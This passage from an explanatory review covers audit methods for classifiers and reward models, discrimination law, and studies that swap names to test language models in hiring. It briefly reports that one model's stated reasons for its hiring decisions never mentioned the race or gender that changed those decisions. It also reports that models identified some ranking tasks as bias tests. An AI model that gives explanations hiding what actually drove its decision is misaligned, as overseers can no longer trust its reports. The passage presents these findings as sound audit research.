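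An audit can also miss a shortcut if the tested cases are too easy. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, then convert the total to a probability. If a drain adds 2 to the log-odds and an obvious pneumothorax has a total of 6 without it, the drain raises the probability only from 0.998 to nearly 1. For an unclear case with a total of −1, it raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. An audit that used mostly obvious cases would find almost no effect, although the drain could change the diagnosis in unclear ones.

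The test may also lack an entire type of case. Gurram's model found none of the 48 pneumothoraces in a new collection of images. He traced this partly to the first stage of training, which had included only four positive examples. After retraining with more cases, the model found 53 of 100 in new patients. Its results on the main test did not change, so that test could not have revealed the fault.

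An edit can also hide the concept's effect by changing something else in the image. If an edit that adds a drain also blurs the edge of the lung, the drain may raise the classifier's score while the blur lowers it, and the average change in score may be close to zero. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who did not know which method had produced each image judged 93.3% of a new editor's changes valid, compared with 82.1% for RadEdit, an earlier tool, so even the better editor failed in about one case in fifteen.

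### Rewriting twice

Text has the same problem. A language model that rewrites a review to make it more positive will often correct the spelling too, and a reward model may respond to both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting the text twice, first to switch the concept and then to switch it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score.

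Suppose the score is A plus B, where A depends on the concept and B on spelling and other side effects. The difference in score between the original and the first rewrite combines the changes in A and B. The language model produced both rewrites, so B should be about the same in each, and the difference between their scores should be just the change in A.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, using "starts with a vowel" as the concept because it should hardly matter to a reward model. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant, corrected the mistakes and scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect on this review is therefore −2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero.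 Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as they added more mistakes, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in averages became more biased.

They then measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using datasets where the association between long reviews and positive sentiment ranged from none to perfect. The simple difference in averages rose as the association got stronger. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

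Reber and colleagues had good reason to expect an effect near zero in these tests, but they couldn't know its exact size. They had no such benchmark for the leading reward models they examined next. For those models, the simple difference in averages gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported preference for long answers may come from the comparison method. Developers had designed one of the reward models to correct this preference in another, and double rewriting also showed less improvement than the simple comparison had suggested.

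The method assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Spelling corrections probably satisfy this assumption, but a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The second rewrite then doesn't cancel the difference in facts, so the estimated effect of length includes the effect of that difference.

The method also assumes that the concept's effect doesn't interact with any flaws the rewrites correct. If a reward model scored long answers higher only when they were badly spelled, the estimated effect of length would be close to zero, because both rewrites would be well spelled.

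## What can each effect show in an audit for reliance on a protected attribute?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts basing decisions. A classifier's reliance on one can be a problem even if the attribute's association with the label always holds, whereas reliance on a shortcut becomes a problem when the association stops holding. If a company's managers have always preferred men, gender will predict whom they hire as long as they keep that preference, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a classifier to use gender.

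### A hiring classifier with and without gender

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and 70% of the men and 50% of the women have relevant experience. In the past, managers hired 75% of the women with experience and 25% of the women without it. For men, both rates were 10 percentage points higher. Suppose also that gender affects who gets experience and shares no common cause with experience or hiring.

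The label is the managers' decision. If we change an applicant from a woman to a man and hold experience fixed, the probability that the managers hire them rises by 0.10. If we let experience change too, the average probability rises from 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. The label effect of gender is therefore 0.10 under an edit intervention and 0.20 under a propagated one.

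A developer trains a classifier to predict these decisions from the applicants' experience alone. For an experienced applicant, the best output is the share of all experienced applicants whom the managers hired, which is (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.2, or about 0.81. For the others, it is (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.8, or about 0.29. Changing the gender on an application doesn't change the output, because the classifier doesn't receive gender as an input. A propagated intervention gives experience to another 20% of applicants, which raises each of their scores by 0.52 and the average score by about 0.10.

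If the developer adds gender to the input, the classifier can reproduce all four historical hiring rates.

| | Effect of gender with experience held fixed | Effect of gender when experience changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions (label) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Classifier given experience only | 0 | 0.10 |
| Classifier given experience and gender | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Two auditors could test the classifier that receives only experience, report gender effects of 0 and 0.10, and both be right.

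Even with gender removed from the input, the classifier also reflects some of the managers' preference. Within each gender, experience raised the hiring rate by 0.50, but the classifier's outputs for applicants with and without experience differ by 0.52. The gap is slightly larger because men, whom the managers preferred, make up 58% of the experienced applicants and 38% of the rest.

### Features that reveal gender

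A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women mention a football club in their applications, whether or not they have experience. The managers ignored the club, but a classifier that receives experience and the club will still use it, because the managers preferred men and the club helps predict which applicants are men. For experienced applicants, the classifier outputs 0.83 if they mention the club and 0.78 if they don't. For applicants without experience, it outputs 0.32 and 0.26.

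This classifier's edit effect of gender is still 0, because the input has no entry for gender. But men now score about 0.035 higher on average than women with the same experience, and the propagated effect rises from 0.10 to 0.14 if we let club membership change with gender as well. An auditor could detect the classifier's use of the club by adding and removing the club in the input, but would first have to suspect that the classifier used it. Conditional Shapley values for gender would be nonzero whether the classifier used the club or only experience.

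Real applications contain many such clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine language models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details had been removed.

Experience also carries information about gender, so it too is a proxy by this definition. Unlike the football club, experience may help people do the job. Neither effect of gender can show whether it does, and the hiring records cannot either, because they contain only the managers' choices.

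### Labels that record past discrimination

The classifier that receives gender matches both label effects exactly because it copies the managers' preference for men. Its misfit and broken link, from the earlier decomposition, are therefore both zero. The classifier that receives only experience falls short of each label effect by about 0.10, which is an improvement here.

Suppose 75% of people with experience and 25% of people without it would do the job well, regardless of gender. If the developer could use job performance as the label, the edit label effect of gender would be 0 and the propagated effect would be 0.10. The other 0.10 of the label effect in the hiring records comes from the managers' preference. An employer who cited the label effect of 0.20 as proof that gender matters for the job would be using the company's own discrimination as a defence.

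Performance records may not solve the problem. They cover only the people the managers hired, and managers who prefer men may also rate men more highly. If the managers' ratings favour men by the same 10 points, gender will have the same effects on the new label as on the old one. An auditor would need an outside check, such as sales figures, to discover the bias.

Even when the label is accurate, a classifier's use of the attribute may be illegal or unfair. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, even though women live longer on average. A classifier that matched the true effect of gender among Toker and colleagues' simulated job applicants would let unequal schooling affect hiring decisions. Whether that is fair depends on what we think employers owe to people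 who had fewer opportunities.

### How the effects relate to discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, covers two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes a protected group and is not "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) illustrates both with criminal records. An employer who judges similar records differently because of an applicant's race commits disparate treatment, while one who rejects everyone with a record may be liable for disparate impact if the rule disproportionately excludes Black applicants.

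The edit model effect comes closest to disparate treatment, because it shows that a classifier scores otherwise identical applications differently. But courts judge decisions, and often motives, rather than average scores. Suppose an employer uses the classifier that receives gender and interviews everyone who scores above 0.5. These are exactly the applicants with experience, so changing the gender on an application never changes the decision, despite its effect of 0.10 on the score. With a cutoff of 0.8, the employer would interview only the men with experience, because women with experience score 0.75.

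A zero edit effect doesn't rule out disparate treatment either, because an employer could deliberately favour members of the football club in order to hire men. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* reports that the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said in October 2026 that the law still forbids requirements that are proxies for intentional discrimination. An average effect of zero may also combine opposite effects on different applicants, each of whom may have a claim.

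Courts often ask whether a protected attribute was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described this test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes, which resembles editing one person's application. With the cutoff of 0.8, gender is a but-for cause of the rejection of every woman with experience. But applicants can also prove a Title VII violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if it didn't decide the outcome.

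A disparate impact analysis starts by comparing selection rates, which measures the association between gender and selection. If the employer interviews only people with experience, it selects 70% of the men and 50% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.71. The EEOC's four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio may not reflect any effect of gender on experience, since the same gap could appear if the employer advertised the job mainly where experienced men would see it.

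The cause at issue in a disparate-impact claim is the employer's practice, not the applicant's gender. Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance* (2026) explains that claimants must identify a specific screening practice and show that it caused the disparity. In the example, we would compare the interviews under the experience requirement with those under another rule, such as drawing names at random. The gap would disappear with random draws, so the requirement causes it. Neither the model effect nor the label effect of gender measures this difference.

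The employer can defend the requirement by showing that it is job-related, which depends on how well experience predicts performance in the job. A large label effect of gender on past hiring doesn't help the employer show this, because it concerns a different concept (gender instead of experience) and a different label (hiring instead of performance).

The two sides in *Mobley v. Workday* may be arguing about different quantities. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants, and says the software "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, the claimants allege that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could affect people with disabilities or illnesses. Both claims could be true, because a classifier with no edit effect can still produce a large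 disparity. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that this was not a ruling on the merits.

### The current position in the United States and the EU

The US government is retreating from disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on it are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer would only have to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to prove that the practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and identify an alternative that works equally well and produces less inequality. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders replied that decades of Supreme Court decisions support enforcing both parts of Title VII as written.

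The opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC also sent the White House a final rule for review. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the agency's guidelines on selecting employees, which have contained the four-fifths rule since 1978. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* points out that disparate-impact liability comes from Title VII itself, so applicants could still sue.

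A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep data for analyzing hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, an auditor could still swap the names on applications, but would find it much harder to tell whether an employer selects fewer women or Black applicants. State and local rules would remain. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection ratios by race and sex, though it doesn't require them to act on a disparity.

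EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, and these rules already apply to employers who use AI. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The original date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act was 2 August 2026, and Slovenia's communications regulator gives the new date as 2 December 2027 (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Annex III includes employment, but not every AI system in that field counts as high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

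The amendments also make some audits easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This helps auditors compare groups, because they can't calculate a selection rate by race without knowing the applicants' race.

### Swapping names on applications

Economists developed the standard test for hiring discrimination to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago (recounted in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Changing the name is an edit intervention, and it is even easier to do with a language model.

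In an early example, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They also removed other clues, such as references to a husband, and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random. Eight language models rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

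Gaebler and colleagues also used GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applications to compare selection rates. When they counted only a top rating as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants. When they also counted a rating of 4, White applicants had the higher rate. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender barely changed the ratios between the groups' selection rates. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from the remaining text, so a model may still be able to infer them when the name is hidden.

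In a much larger test, Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles and asked whether to call each applicant. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5 answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or answered yes more often for Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that clearly favoured men, while most of the others favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

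Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, probably due to changes in how developers train them. But they tested only one older model, and Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite preference in a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2024. Developers may have changed the model between versions, or the results may differ because the two studies used different applications.

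The averages in this test also hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The reported gap implies that the model favored the applicant with the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the one with the White name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, and swapping one White name for another would show how many to expect from a change of name alone.

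The measured effect also depends on the baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate's résumé lower with both male and female names than with no name. This is an effect of having a name at all. Measuring the effect of gender requires comparing a male name with a female one.

### Why audits disagree

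A name swap can give different results when the rest of the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés from the information technology sector and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the differences in interview rates were small, at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models. When the prompt also included a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the differences were as large as 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

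GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when given a company description from Meta's careers page. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when they also had to be highly selective. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, though Karvonen and Marks had suspected that those phrases caused the gap.

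Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. An auditor who read the explanations without swapping the names would have missed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race. They removed the identifying details from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network, choosing either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. This is still an edit intervention, but it edits the college rather than race. A college may also signal prestige or location, so the difference alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. They therefore suppressed the directions in the models' activations that separated race and gender in a different dataset, and the college effect shrank substantially.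 This supports the interpretation that the models were responding to race, although those directions could also represent things correlated with race.

More recent models did better in a test with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Versions of each text differed only in the name. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, a difference within the margin of error.

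This result doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran didn't add company descriptions to their prompts or tell the models to be highly selective. They also switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could. Until somebody tests current models with the realistic prompts, Vohra and Ravikiran's result shows only that the bare prompts produce little difference. They warn against treating it as a certificate of fairness.

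To find out what their test could detect, the researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the rankings of emergency patients. The test reliably found disparities of 0.25 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed smaller ones. Being first in the list improved an applicant's rank by about 0.11 positions. This effect was nominally larger than that of any demographic group in the rankings, but the difference was within the margin of error.

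When four applications in a ranking were identical except for names that signalled race, the models always ranked them as tied. But they also did this when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such rankings were for, the models usually described them as a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications also differed, and rotated the names so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often.

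An association can easily be mistaken for an effect, as one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks shows. In a smaller sample with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only −0.01.

All of these audits measure edit model effects rather than propagated ones. They don't measure a label effect either, so they can't show whether the employers' own decisions were biased.

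### Counterfactual fairness

Some researchers have turned the propagated effect into a standard of fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute and X(a) the input the person would have had in group a. For a person in group a with input x, every output y and every other group a′, the classifier f must satisfy:

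P(f(X(a)) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(f(X(a′)) = y | X=x, A=a)

Checking this requires a structural causal model. We use what we know about the person to infer the values of the noise terms, then propagate the change in gender as Toker and colleagues did and run the classifier on the result. Several noise values may fit what we know, so the definition compares probabilities.

For example, suppose an applicant's years of experience equal a personal term plus 2 if the applicant is a man. A woman with 5 years would have had 7 as a man, so a classifier that gives higher scores for more years is unfair to her by this standard. A classifier that first subtracts 2 from every man's years is fair, because it then uses only the personal term.

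But this classifier has a nonzero edit effect, since changing "man" to "woman" on an application with 5 years of experience raises the corrected figure from 3 to 5. A classifier that rewards experience therefore can't pass both an edit test and a counterfactual fairness test here, and an auditor has to decide which test is appropriate. The correction may also be illegal, since Title VII forbids employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by sex.

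The requirement is even stricter in the earlier example, where the input shows only whether an applicant has experience. At least 20% of applicants would have experience if they were men but not if they were women. A classifier is counterfactually fair to them only if it gives the same score with and without experience, which means giving everybody the same score.

*Counterfactual Fairness* defends the approach as a way to compensate for social biases instead of ignoring protected attributes, and accepts that this reduces accuracy. One advantage is that the classifier doesn't have to match the label effect, so it need not copy the managers' preference for men. One objection is that experience may be a legitimate reason to hire someone, even if men had more chances to get it. Later versions of the idea let the user make this moral judgement by choosing which paths from gender to the prediction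 are acceptable.

The standard also depends on facts that nobody can observe. Different causal models may fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to decide which are closest to the actual one.

### Can we change sex or race and hold everything else fixed?

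*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection, arguing that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that we can intervene on one causal path and leave the others unchanged. A graph with an arrow from sex to experience therefore treats the two as separate things.

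For example, suppose being a woman in a society partly consists of others expecting you to interrupt your career to care for children. The link between sex and career breaks then isn't purely causal. If we change an applicant's sex but keep the expectations and their consequences fixed, it isn't clear that we have changed sex in the relevant sense. A propagated intervention has a similar problem, because we have to say what is part of sex and what is an effect of it.

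Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category and asking how its social meaning would change if those features were different. They think we need such an account before we can debate what counts as discrimination. This would be a large change for auditors, who would have to agree on what a category consists of before they could measure anything.

A common reply is that an audit can change a signal of sex or race, such as the name on a résumé, and observe how the decision-maker responds, without changing anyone's sex or race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which also swaps names on résumés, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not for a person's true demographics. Gaebler and colleagues checked their signals by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. For most models and groups, the answers matched the intended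 values in more than 90% of cases.

This reply works for edit model effects, because we can replace one name with another while holding the rest of the text fixed, and the difference in output is a fact about the classifier. It doesn't work for counterfactual fairness or the propagated effects in the hiring example, which concern what a woman's experience would have been if she had been a man. Auditors who accept the objection can still compare selection rates between men and women, because that comparison involves no intervention.

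The reply also makes the result depend on the choice of signal. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names suggest social class as well as race, and that their design can't separate the two. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites Tonneau and colleagues' analysis of 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias.

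Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here. Suppose a model scores a name lower because it associates the name with poor neighbourhoods. An auditor who regards class as separate from race would look for names that signal race alone and might find no effect. An auditor who thinks such associations are part of what race means in that society would keep the original names and report discrimination. More tests can't settle which is right, because the auditors disagree about what race is, not about how the model behaves.
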